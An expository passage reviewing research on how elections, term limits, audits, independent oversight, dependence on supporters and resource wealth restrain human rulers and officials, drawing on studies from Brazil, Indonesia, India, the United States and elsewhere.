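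Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, proposed that the missing variable was competence. In the early decades, most term-limited governors came from states that allowed only one term, so voters had never had a chance to judge them as governors. After many of those states began allowing two terms, a typical term-limited governor had won re-election and had a full term's experience. These governors still faced no election, but they were better at the job, which concealed the effect of the lost incentive.

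To separate the effect of re-election incentives from that of competence, Alt and colleagues studied 14 states that moved from a one-term limit to a two-term limit, using data from 1950 to 2000. They compared two groups of governors with a baseline of first-term governors who could not run again. First-term governors who could run again had won the same number of elections as the baseline group, so any difference should come from the incentive. Second-term governors who could not run again also lacked that incentive, so any difference between them and the baseline group should come from competence.

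| Outcome, compared with first-term governors who could not run again | First term, could run again | Second term, could not run again |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | 4.8% lower | 4.1% lower |
| State taxes per person | 3.9% lower | 3.0% lower |
| Interest rate on state borrowing | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 percentage points lower |
| Economic growth per year | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 percentage points higher (not significant) |

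The two effects were about equally large. The competence effect includes both voters removing weak governors and re-elected governors learning in office, and the study's design cannot separate the two. Part of the effect might also come from better candidates running once the job could last longer, although Alt and colleagues found only a small rise in governors' previous political experience.

None of these outcomes measures honesty. In *Term Limits*, a guide to the research, Fowler (2024) points out that people disagree about whether higher taxes and spending are bad, and regards growth and borrowing costs as better measures. Fowler also describes a study in which state legislators sponsored fewer bills, did less in committee and missed more votes once they could not run again. The study compared legislators with their own earlier records, so differences between good and bad politicians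 cannot explain the decline.

Evidence from Italy points more towards competence than accountability. Boetti, Franzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Separating the Accountability and Competence Effects of Mayors on Municipal Spending*, studied 1,203 municipalities from 1998 to 2015. Italian mayors could serve two terms, but a departing mayor's deputy could run for the job. The researchers reasoned that a final-term mayor whose deputy was running still had something at stake in the election. Yet these mayors spent no less than final-term mayors whose deputies were not running. First-term mayors with experience in the municipal executive, however, spent less than newcomers.

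This is a weaker test of the re-election incentive than the Brazilian and American comparisons, because a mayor may care much less about a deputy's victory than about her own. Low spending can also reflect neglect rather than thrift. But the Italian and American results both suggest that much of the benefit of elections comes from who stays in office. In the money experiments, a questionnaire about honesty did not identify leaders who could withstand more power. Voters deciding whether to re-elect someone have better evidence, because they have seen how that person used power.

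### Fear of losing power

The prospect of losing office makes people behave better in the model, but Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2019), in *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it*, found that it can also make them behave worse. They surveyed 159 Dutch supervisors, each paired with an employee. The supervisors reported how much they feared that subordinates were undermining them or wanted their job, and the employees rated how often their supervisor did self-serving things such as taking credit for others' work. Employees rated more fearful supervisors as more self-serving, with a correlation of 0.28 in this survey and 0.41 in a second survey of 56 teams. In both surveys the link was stronger where people saw the workplace as highly competitive.

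Selfish bosses may have good reason to fear their staff, so Wisse and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 387 American supervisors to imagine directing a marketing team. Half read that their employees were loyal, and half read that their employees were slacking, sabotaging them and trying to take their job. The second group said they would be more likely to serve themselves than the first group did, by a little under half a standard deviation. The difference was clear when the company rewarded only its top performers, but small enough to be due to chance when the company discouraged rivalry.

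This experiment measured intentions, and some supervisors may have wanted to punish disloyal employees regardless of how they felt about losing power. Nobody in the three studies faced an election. The results are still consistent with the model, in which a leader's restraint depends on how much misconduct would change the chance of keeping the job. Someone who expects to lose the job whatever she does is in much the same position as someone in a final term, and so is a mayor who is certain to win. Elections should therefore restrain people most when the result is in doubt and their conduct could decide it.

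### Hamilton against term limits

Alexander Hamilton described the final-term problem almost two centuries before economists modelled it. In *Federalist 72* (reproduced by Teaching American History), a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution, he argued against any limit on how often a president could be re-elected. A greedy president who knew he had to leave would take as much as he could. If he could hope to stay, he might settle for the ordinary benefits of office, so that "his avarice might be a guard upon his avarice". An ambitious president who had to leave might try to keep power by force.

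Hamilton also objected that term limits would deprive a country of experienced leaders, even in the middle of a war, and would make policy unstable because each new president would want to change it. The competence effect that Alt and colleagues measured gives some support to his point about experience.

Thomas Jefferson considered the lack of term limits one of the Constitution's greatest defects. Supporters of rotation, the practice of making office-holders step down regularly, expected that a president who could not run again would be more independent, and that the public would be safer from a leader who wanted to rule for life.

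Fowler gives modern reasons for wanting politicians to be more independent of voters. Politicians seeking re-election may favour measures that voters can see, such as intrusive airport security, over less visible ones that work better, such as gathering intelligence. They may also keep too many people in prison, because voters are more likely to hear about a dangerous person who was released than about someone held needlessly. Politicians in their final term escape this pressure, but they may work less or follow their own preferences.

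Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that even that can help voters. A limit makes office less valuable, so politicians whose aims differ from the voters' have less reason to hide them. In the earlier example, 60% of corrupt mayors behaved well in their first term. Suppose a limit reduced that to 30%. There would be more corruption in first terms, but voters would then re-elect 50 honest mayors and only 15 corrupt ones, so about 77% of second-term mayors would be honest instead of 63%. Smart and Sturm show that a two-term limit can therefore leave voters better off overall. A one-term limit could not, because voters would have no chance to act on what they had learned about a mayor.

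Hamilton also doubted that term limits would protect the public from a leader determined to stay. He thought a popular leader could persuade people that the limit unfairly restricted their right to choose.

### How presidents stay on

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) traced 234 incumbent presidents in 106 countries from 2000 onwards. About a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay in power, as did about half of those outside the strongest democracies. None of those who tried simply ignored the constitution. They used five methods, sometimes more than one at a time.

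| Method | How often it worked |
|---|---|
| Amend the constitution to extend or remove the limit | Failed in 40% of attempts |
| Adopt a new constitution and start counting terms again | Worked every time |
| Get the courts to reinterpret the limit | Failed once |
| Install a successor whom the president can control | Failed in two-thirds of attempts |
| Delay the election, citing instability | Worked in about two-thirds of attempts |

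These success rates do not show which method would work best for a given president, because those who can get a new constitution or a favourable ruling probably already control the institutions that might have stopped them. In about two-thirds of cases, presidents tried to amend the constitution, perhaps because an amendment gives the firmest legal footing. But an amendment requires a large majority and gives opponents a visible event to organise against.

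About a third of the presidents who tried to stay past their term limits failed, usually because of popular resistance. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the national legislature. Broad coalitions of parties, students, unions, businesses and clergy were especially effective. Courts were much less effective. Versteeg and colleagues found only one that stopped a president, Colombia's Constitutional Court, which prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term. Niger's court tried and failed. In 30% of the cases where a president did stay on, courts had helped him do so.

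Mature democracies have had similar arguments. The American constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, but the legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar has argued that a president could stay in power for up to 16 years by alternating between the presidency and the vice-presidency. *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) describes how debate about such loopholes revived when the Trump Organization began selling "Trump 2028" merchandise.

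Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, suggest making term limits easier to accept by letting presidents return later. They argue that would-be authoritarians are then more likely to leave, and that rival politicians can grow stronger in the meantime. In principle, the hope of returning should also reduce the final-term problem. Hamilton expected that hope to have little effect because a return would seem remote and uncertain, and Brazil's experience supports him. Mayors there may run again after sitting out a term, but only 12% of those in their second term in 2001–2004 won in 2008.

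A temporary exit also gives rivals little chance if the departing president controls the successor. Vladimir Putin reached the Russian constitution's limit of two consecutive terms in 2008. Dmitry Medvedev was president for the next four years, but Putin continued to run the country and then returned to the presidency.

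## Do audits and independent oversight bodies reduce abuse?

A mayor in her last permitted term doesn't have to worry about re-election, but she can still go to prison for abusing her office. Audit offices, courts and inspectorates can act at any point in a term and demand records that voters never see. How much they restrain her depends on how likely they are to catch any abuse and what penalties she would face.

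Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, traces this reasoning back at least to the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, who proposed in 1974 that the right combination of monitoring and punishment could control corruption. Let g again be the gain from an abuse, q the chance that someone catches and punishes him, and F the penalty, including any money he has to hand back. If he cares only about gains and losses, he will refrain when

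q × F > g

The penalty needed to deter theft doubles each time the chance of punishment halves. Suppose a village official could steal $1,000 from a road project and has a 4% chance of being caught and punished. To deter the theft, the penalty must exceed $1,000 ÷ 0.04, or $25,000. If the chance were 50%, a penalty above $2,000 would be enough.

Harsh punishments can make up for a shortage of auditors only up to a point, because an official cannot pay more than he owns and the law usually limits fines and prison terms. In the parts of rural Java that Olken studied, a typical person spent about $15 a month, so nobody could have collected a fine of $25,000. If the worst available penalty costs the official $5,000, the chance of punishment has to exceed 20% to deter the $1,000 theft. The largest abuses are the hardest to deter when the maximum penalty is fixed, and a theft of $6,000 would be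 worth it to him even if he were certain to be caught.

Inspection is also only the first step towards punishment. If auditors visit every project but find usable proof in one corrupt project out of five, and prosecutors act on a quarter of those cases, q is only 5%. The official has to guess these odds, so a check can work by changing his estimate of them.

### Auditing every road

Olken tested the effect of raising the chance of an audit from about 4% to near certainty. He studied 608 villages in Java that were about to surface dirt roads with rock and gravel, using grants from a national programme. A typical grant was $8,800, more than a village's ordinary annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. Olken randomly chose 283 villages to be told, before construction began, that government auditors would definitely come and read out their findings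 at a public meeting.

To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. He counted as missing the difference between what a village reported spending and what the engineers estimated the road had cost. Some material is lost even on an honest project, so he built four short test roads to measure that loss. The estimates of missing money depend on this calibration, but the comparison between groups of villages depends on it much less.

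About 27.7% of spending was missing in villages with the usual low chance of an audit, and 19.2% where an audit was certain. The gap of 8.5 percentage points just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. When Olken compared only villages in the same district that had been in the programme equally long, the gap shrank to 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. But when he included the culverts and walls built alongside the roads, every version of the analysis gave a reduction of about nine points. The audits probably reduced theft, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

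Auditors visited some villages during construction and others only after the engineers had taken their measurements. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups of villages, which suggests that the threat of an audit mattered more than any corrections the auditors required.

Olken made inspections 25 times as likely, but the chance of a criminal penalty stayed low. This helps explain why nearly a fifth of the money was still missing when everyone knew that auditors were coming. The auditors found fault in 90% of villages, but mostly with procedure. Half the villages kept their daily ledgers incorrectly, 38% had not followed the rules on bids from suppliers, and 17% lacked receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious, but it doesn't prove theft, and prosecutors rarely pursued village officials anyway.

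Shame and lost votes were probably the larger threats to village heads. Audits had their greatest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimated that they would cut missing spending to about 6% in those villages. Audits and elections seem to have strengthened each other there.

The audits may also have increased nepotism. They made relatives of the project's head 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials 8 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30% of all households had such work. The auditors did not check who got the jobs, so officials may have switched from stealing money to favouring their families. Alternatively, officials who were nervous about the audits may have wanted workers they could trust. Olken leans towards favouritism, because well-connected villagers, who should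 also have been reliable workers, did not gain jobs in the same way, but he considers the evidence only suggestive.

Even so, the audits were good value. Each cost about $335 and reduced missing spending by about $468, not counting the benefit of a longer-lasting road.

### Asking villagers to keep watch

Villagers have their own reasons to want a good road, so Olken also tried to involve them. The building team had to explain its spending at three public meetings before it could receive more money or close the project. Anyone could attend, but people in Java consider it rude to turn up without an invitation, and the village head usually decided whom to invite. In some randomly chosen villages, Olken's staff distributed 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In others, they also attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations and had a summary of the replies read out.

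The table shows the change in missing spending, in percentage points. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the looser 10% level.

| What Olken added | Main road costs | Materials | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | −8.5* | −7.8 | −7.7 |
| Invitations | −2.1 | +1.4 | −18.7* |
| Invitations and comment forms | −2.2 | −2.8 | −9.9 |

The invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting, an increase of roughly 40%. They also made meetings about 50% more likely to discuss possible corruption, but such discussions remained rare. The newcomers reduced the theft of wages but had no measurable effect on the theft of materials, which made up most of the cost.

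Olken's explanation is that a labourer who catches someone stealing his wages may get them back, while a villager who catches someone stealing gravel takes on all the trouble and shares the benefit with the whole village. The invitations did less to protect wages where more workers came from outside the village and could not attend, which supports his explanation.

Comment forms worked only when the village leadership had no part in handing them out. Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 points, depending on the analysis, when pupils took the forms home from school, but it did not fall when neighbourhood heads distributed them. Replies in the villages where the heads gave out the forms were more favourable even though more money was missing, which suggests that the heads chose friendly households.

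Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's experiment and found that participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without a guaranteed audit, but had no such effect in villages that had one. Olken's averages combine the two groups, which would hide such a pattern. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that people make less effort to keep watch when they expect professionals to do it. If so, the combined benefit of audits and public participation is smaller than the sum of their separate benefits.

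### Police patrols and fire alarms

Routine audits and villagers' complaints reflect a more general choice between looking for problems and responding to reports of them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways the United States Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress looks for trouble itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, then steps in when they complain.

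In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik explains McCubbins and Schwartz's reasoning. Legislators want to be re-elected, so they want credit for solving problems that voters care about. Patrols are expensive, and much of the time goes to matters that upset nobody. Alarms leave the watching to other people and direct legislators to the complaints that matter politically. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress may firmly control the agencies even if it rarely patrols.

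Others accept the description but are less reassured. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites political scientist Morris Fiorina's observation that oversight takes time and effort and earns legislators few votes. Legislators' interest in headlines may then determine which abuses receive attention. Magazinnik also presents Rachel Potter's objection that agencies often act first and can write procedural rules that constrain their own actions in ways that suit them. Still, Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight significantly influences agencies, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it.

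Oversight that relies on complaints works only if someone notices the abuse, has a reason to report it and is able to do so. Each of these conditions could fail in Olken's villages. Almost all the missing money came from overstated quantities rather than inflated prices, but villagers' suspicions of corruption tracked inflated prices and were essentially unrelated to missing quantities. Few people had a personal reason to complain about gravel, and neighbourhood heads could keep the comment forms from their critics. Complaints are therefore most useful against abuses with an identifiable victim, such as an unpaid worker. Finding losses that are hidden or spread over many people requires inspections.

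### Does one audit deter the next theft?

Few governments can afford to audit everything. In Brazil's audit lottery, an eligible municipality had on average a 1.3% chance of being picked in each draw. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) examined whether an audit changes behaviour after the auditors have left.

The lottery picked 272 of the 1,949 audited municipalities more than once. Among municipalities selected in the same draw and state, chance determined which had been audited before, so Avis and colleagues could compare those with municipalities facing their first audit. Auditors found about 8% fewer corrupt acts in the previously audited municipalities. A past audit did not change the official odds of another, so mayors had presumably come to expect a greater chance of being caught or a worse punishment.

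The true effect may be larger, because news of audits probably deterred corruption in some of the comparison municipalities too. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour was associated with 7.5% less corruption. Neighbours' audits made no difference where there was no local media.

An audit also made legal action (a police crackdown on corruption or the conviction of a mayor) about 20% more likely. This was a rise of about half a percentage point, from 2.6% of municipalities a year. Auditors can supply evidence but rely on others to prosecute, and almost all of the rise occurred in municipalities that had their own judicial district, where the increase was 35%.

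Past audits did not reduce mismanagement, such as missing paperwork. That makes sense if people make these mistakes because they don't know the rules, since threats deter only deliberate acts. However, these data don't cleanly separate corruption from mismanagement. Avis and colleagues counted as corruption every irregularity that the audit agency had coded as moderate or severe. Dahis and colleagues point out that the agency's "serious" category includes failures such as not setting up a municipal commission on child labour. The 8% is also a reduction in the number of acts, and the amount of money stolen may have fallen by more or less than that.

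Mayors might also have learned to hide corruption better. Avis and colleagues found no sign that audited municipalities switched between embezzlement, rigged purchasing and inflated invoices, or moved spending to other sectors. Auditors also did not find less corruption when they returned to the same sectors. Mayors therefore probably did not move their corruption elsewhere, but these tests would not detect a way of hiding it that worked equally well everywhere.

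### Fear of voters or fear of judges?

An audit could reduce corruption because mayors fear the voters, because they fear prosecution or disgrace, because voters replace the worst mayors, or because more honest people run. Avis and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with several comparisons.

Some mayors were audited twice in a single term. No election came between the audits, so neither voters' choices nor new candidates could explain a change in corruption. Corruption under these mayors was still about 13% lower than in places without a past audit. If fear of voters were responsible, the reduction should have been larger among first-term mayors, who could run again. It was not, although the estimate was imprecise.

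Among re-elected mayors, corruption was about 15% lower in municipalities with a past audit. This reduction was only 2 percentage points larger than in the first comparison, so voters removing corrupt mayors seems to explain little of it. Where a new mayor had won an open seat, the reduction was about 12%, so there was no sign that audits had attracted better candidates. Subtracting one estimate from another assumes that the effects add up, and the margins of error are wide enough to hide modest differences.

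Avis and colleagues therefore also fitted a formal model. In it, a mayor who cannot run again puts an amount of effort γ into stealing. Stronger legal and social penalties make γ smaller. A mayor who can run again puts in

γ × [1 − βχη(γ/2 + E)]

Here β is the weight she gives to the future, χ is the chance that voters find out how much she took, η is how strongly their votes respond, and E is the value of holding office for its own sake. If voters never find out, χ is zero, the bracket equals 1, and both mayors steal the same amount. An audit that works through voters should raise χ, and one that works through prosecutors should lower γ.

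The researchers estimated the model from 319 audits done before the 2012 election. They could not distinguish χ from zero in municipalities with or without a past audit, but γ was lower in those with a past audit. They attributed 94% of the reduction in corruption to penalties other than losing an election.

This agrees with Dahis and colleagues' finding that, in the same period, mayors who could run again were no more honest than those who could not. But the difference in γ was significant only at the 10% level, and γ covers damage to a mayor's reputation as well as legal punishment. The evidence that prosecution was the main deterrent is reasonable but indirect.

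Avis and colleagues also used the model to simulate policies. Raising non-electoral penalties by 5% appeared to reduce corruption by about 20%, while making voters 5 percentage points more likely to learn of corruption reduced it by 9% among first-term mayors and 1% among second-term mayors. The 20% figure deserves caution because the model measures corruption as the logarithm of the number of corrupt acts. That logarithm averages about 4, so a 5% reduction lowers it by 0.2, which means nearly a fifth fewer acts. A different scale could give a much smaller figure.

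### Telling voters before they vote

Brazilian voters had responded to audits a few years earlier. The 17% fall in corrupt mayors' chances of re-election comes from a 2008 study by Ferraz and Finan, who compared mayors whose audit results came out before the 2004 municipal elections with mayors audited afterwards. Because the lottery set the timing, they could compare mayors with similar levels of corruption whose voters did or did not have the auditors' findings.

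When Avis and colleagues tried the same approach for the 2008 elections, they found no statistical evidence that voters punished corruption. The test was limited, because few audits took place after that election for comparison and the agency had changed what it inspected. The agency had also stopped issuing short summaries, which had worked as press releases, and instead posted the full reports, which averaged 85 pages. Publication probably helps only if journalists and voters can use what is published. In Puerto Rico, too, audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption, but only temporarily.

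### Raising the odds or the penalty

Dahis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Axbard, which found that convicting corrupt officials in the Philippines deterred others. This is consistent with courts deterring corruption more reliably than voters do. It also fits the idea that audits do little to deter abuse when there is no prospect of punishment.

A higher chance of being audited can also reduce abuse. In 2009, the Brazilian agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. According to Avis and colleagues, Zamboni and Litschig studied this experiment and found that raising the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about a fifth.

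Better targeting could make corruption more likely to be caught without paying for more audits. Ash and colleagues (2025), whose work Dahis and colleagues summarise, used past audits to train a machine-learning system to predict corruption from municipal budgets. They estimated that targeting audits with these predictions could uncover nearly twice as many corrupt municipalities at the same audit rate.

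If targeting audits doubled the chance of catching a mayor whose budget looks suspicious, half the penalty would be enough to deter her. But a mayor whose budget looks clean would face less risk than under a lottery, and officials who learned which patterns trigger an audit could adjust their accounts to avoid them. Targeting would also lose the lottery's protection against political bias. Targeting some audits and choosing others at random would keep part of each advantage, and the random audits would show whether the predictions used for targeting still worked.

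### Who checks the auditors?

This assumes that auditors report what they find. If they take bribes, more audits may only lead officials to share the proceeds with more people. Brazil's agency guards against this by recruiting auditors through a competitive exam, paying them well, sending them in teams and choosing at random which projects they inspect.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, by contrast, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this system at 473 plants, most of them textile factories. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

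To check the plants' actual emissions, the researchers had independent engineers repeat some of the readings. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants under the normal system met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to comply but not implausibly low.

The rules were already strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. But these rules did not remove auditors' main incentive, which was to please the plant so it would hire them again.

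Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system for two years. They chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, they also based pay on accuracy, giving the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

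Across all pollutants, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to around 5%. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The reductions were mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from a regulator that regularly used its powers. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten.

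Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution under the new one, in which the plant wasn't paying them. So the improvement did not come merely from finding more honest auditors, because the same firms became more truthful. This is encouraging for anyone designing an oversight body, which has to rely on ordinary people.

The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because all the plants in the new system received all of the changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others to work. Without repeat checks, auditors could take bribes on top of their higher pay, and lenient auditors would still attract customers if repeat checks were introduced without random assignment. Some misreporting continued under the new system. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14%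 of the engineers' readings.

The engineers who check the auditors may need checking too. In Gujarat, they came from colleges that were not allowed to audit these plants, so they had no customers to please. This worked for two years, but Olken warns that over a longer period officials and auditors may get to know each other well enough to arrange bribes. He suggests rotating auditors often, or auditing less often with heavier penalties, though the second option depends on how high penalties can go.

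Independent oversight can also discourage officials from doing their jobs. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, presents a choice between two imperfect kinds of monitor. Those inside an agency tend to be biased against the members of the public it deals with, while those outside it can make officials worry too much about being investigated. A police officer worried about complaints might avoid a justified arrest, and an auditor who counts only wrongful arrests would record this as an improvement.

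## Does depending on other people restrain a ruler?

Courts and auditors can do little against a ruler who appoints the judges and commands the police. But she still needs officers to make arrests, clerks to keep records and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both, and any of these people could refuse.

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, set out a theory of how much such a refusal matters. Emerson, a sociologist, thought it meaningless to call someone powerful without naming the people they have power over, since the same person can dominate one neighbour and obey another. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and proposed that

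P(A over B) = D(B on A)

where D(B on A) is B's dependence on A. It rises with how much B wants something that A can provide, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere, allowing for the cost of switching. The same equation holds with A and B swapped, so a ruler who needs her subjects is also partly in their power.

### When a second supplier arrives

Emerson left the exact formula for dependence open. One simple measure is how much a ruler would lose if people stopped cooperating and she turned to her best alternative. Suppose a port earns her $10 million a month and only the local dockers can run it. They threaten to strike unless she stops seizing farmland, which brings her $3 million a month. A strike would cost her more than ending the seizures, so she should give in.

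Now suppose a foreign company offers to run the port with its own crews for $1 million a month more than the dockers cost. A strike would then cost her $1 million a month instead of $10 million, which is too little to stop her from seizing more land, even though the dockers are as skilled and as angry as before.

In Emerson's own example, two children who have only each other to play with tend to take turns. If a third child moves in and befriends just one of them, the child with two playmates needs the first one less and will slowly come to dominate, even if nobody understands why.

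Emerson described four ways to restore the balance. The weaker child can lose interest in playing, find other friends, or make the stronger one value the friendship more, perhaps through praise. Weaker parties can also form a coalition and bargain together, which is how Emerson interpreted Marx's call for workers to unite.

Coalitions matter most for restraining rulers, because a ruler can usually replace any one docker by the next morning. She depends on the dockers as a group, which restrains her only if they can act together. But each docker would rather someone else took the risk, much as Olken's villagers had little reason to protest about stolen gravel.

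Depending on people gives a ruler a reason to treat them well, but also a reason to need them less or weaken their bargaining power. Rulers can do this by banning unions or by cultivating alternatives to the people they rely on. Many have split their armed forces into rival services so that no commander becomes indispensable.

### Attention is not concern

Susan Fiske proposed that people pay attention to those their outcomes depend on. If so, a ruler who needs her subjects should at least notice what they want. Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, found that powerful people can be very attentive to others, but not because they need them.

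The researchers asked 82 American undergraduates to play either a professor or a student in an email exchange with four other people, whose messages were scripted. Professors decided on requests, such as one for a meeting before a deadline, and students had to accept the answer. Each email contained one fact relevant to the request and one irrelevant fact, for example that the sender had once played on the amateur golf circuit. Afterwards, professors remembered an average of 5.8 of the 12 relevant facts and students only 1.6. The pattern held when other participants played judges and attorneys, roles none of them had held in real life.

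But the professors and judges did not depend on the people writing to them. They paid attention, Overbeck and Park think, because their role made them responsible for answering requests. In a third experiment, judges also had to make administrative decisions about the court. Their memory advantage over attorneys shrank, with judges recalling 4.7 of 6 relevant facts and attorneys 3.6, and they were hardly better at matching facts to people. So a sense of duty can make the powerful attentive to people they don't depend on, but other duties can distract them.

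In *Power and the objectification of social targets* (2008), Gruenfeld, Inesi and colleagues found across six studies that people with power chose whom to approach based more on usefulness to their own goals than people with little power or people in a neutral condition did. Other qualities mattered less. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Objects of Power*, Gruenfeld suggests that subordinates should talk openly about their own goals with the person in power, but acknowledges that people with little power find such conversations harder to start.

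A ruler can pay close attention to someone useful and still be indifferent or cruel to him. If she needs a general, she may learn about his debts, his ambitions and his children's schools, and she could use that knowledge to keep him happy or to blackmail him. If she held back only because she needed him, that restraint would end when someone else could do his job, whereas a ruler who cared about him would still treat him well after he retired.

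### How many supporters does a ruler need?

A ruler who depends on a few people can treat them generously and rob everyone else. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2003) develops this idea into selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader must keep. The coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy but only a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

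Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash or government contracts, or with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone. Suppose a ruler has $10 million to spend. She could divide it among her supporters or build clinics worth $100 to each of the country's two million adults.

| Supporters she must keep | Cash for each supporter | Value of clinics to each supporter |
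|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $100 |
| 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 | $100 |

The clinics would create benefits worth $200 million, but a ruler who needs only 1,000 supporters does better by giving them cash. If she needs more than 100,000, clinics are the cheaper way to keep their loyalty, so she should build them even if she cares only about staying in office.

Supporters' loyalty also depends on the size of the selectorate. A challenger can promise a large reward to anyone who helps him seize power, but he cannot credibly promise to keep them on afterwards. In the theory, a defector's chance of a place in the new ruler's lasting coalition is W/S, where W is the size of the coalition and S the size of the selectorate. If W is 1,000 and S is a million, the chance is one in a thousand, so supporters have much to lose by defecting. The current ruler can then keep them loyal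 fairly cheaply and keep the rest of the money for herself. If W is 500,000 and S is still a million, the chance is one in two, and she has to do more to keep their loyalty.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the theory with Leopold II, who ruled two countries at once. In Belgium, he needed the cooperation of a parliament and its voters, and the country industrialised and expanded schooling. In the Congo Free State, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he needed little more than a small army and some company agents, who forced Congolese people to collect rubber and killed and mutilated them on an enormous scale. This is one of the few comparisons that hold the ruler's character constant. But racism and distance also separated Leopold's Congolese subjects from his Belgian ones, so the number of people whose support he needed cannot be the whole explanation.

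The statistical evidence is harder to interpret. Nobody can count the people a dictator needs, so the researchers inferred coalition size from whether a regime was military and how open and competitive its politics were, which is very close to measuring democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argued that the original analysis had not controlled for democracy properly and that most of its results disappeared when they did so. The theory's creators ran new tests in which coalition size still predicted many of the outcomes. There is good evidence that broad-based governments provide more public goods, but less evidence that coalition size is the reason.

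### How foragers stop a bully

People restrained would-be rulers long before they had parliaments. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) surveyed reports on dozens of small societies, many of them mobile foragers, and asked why their leaders had so little power. He argued that the rest of the group dominates anyone who tries to dominate it, an arrangement he called a reverse dominance hierarchy.

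The group usually begins with gossip and ridicule. Among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, people mock the meat a successful hunter brings home to keep him from thinking of himself as a chief. If someone persists in giving orders, people may ignore him, shun him, move away without him or, as a last resort, kill him.

In Emerson's terms, this is a coalition of weaker people against a strong one, and conditions in a band favour it. A band may have only a few dozen members, so they can agree quickly. Even the best hunter has bad weeks and needs a share of other people's meat. Boehm also stressed that hunting weapons allow a weak person to kill a strong one, so a bully depends on the others choosing not to kill him.

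Boehm relied on ethnographers' accounts, which may over-report dramatic episodes, and in many of these societies the equality was mainly among men. Some foragers were not egalitarian at all. Societies on the Pacific Northwest coast, where people stored large catches of salmon and families controlled the best fishing sites, had hereditary nobles and slaves. Threatening to leave is less effective when someone else controls the food people would leave behind. So Boehm's evidence is best taken as showing that a group can restrain a strong individual when its members can coordinate and can leave without losing too much.

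### Does oil money free rulers from their subjects?

Modern governments depend on their citizens for taxes. If this makes them more accountable, governments funded by oil should be less accountable. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross suggested that their governments could keep taxes low, spend freely to win loyalty and pay for strong security forces.

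But oil states may differ from other states for reasons that predate the oil, so Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that the effect began only around the end of the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit, but after a wave of nationalisations the money went to governments. This account fits the theory better than the original claim did, because oil can free a ruler from taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money. But Andersen and Ross proposed the dividing line after others had already looked at the data, so it needs support from other evidence.

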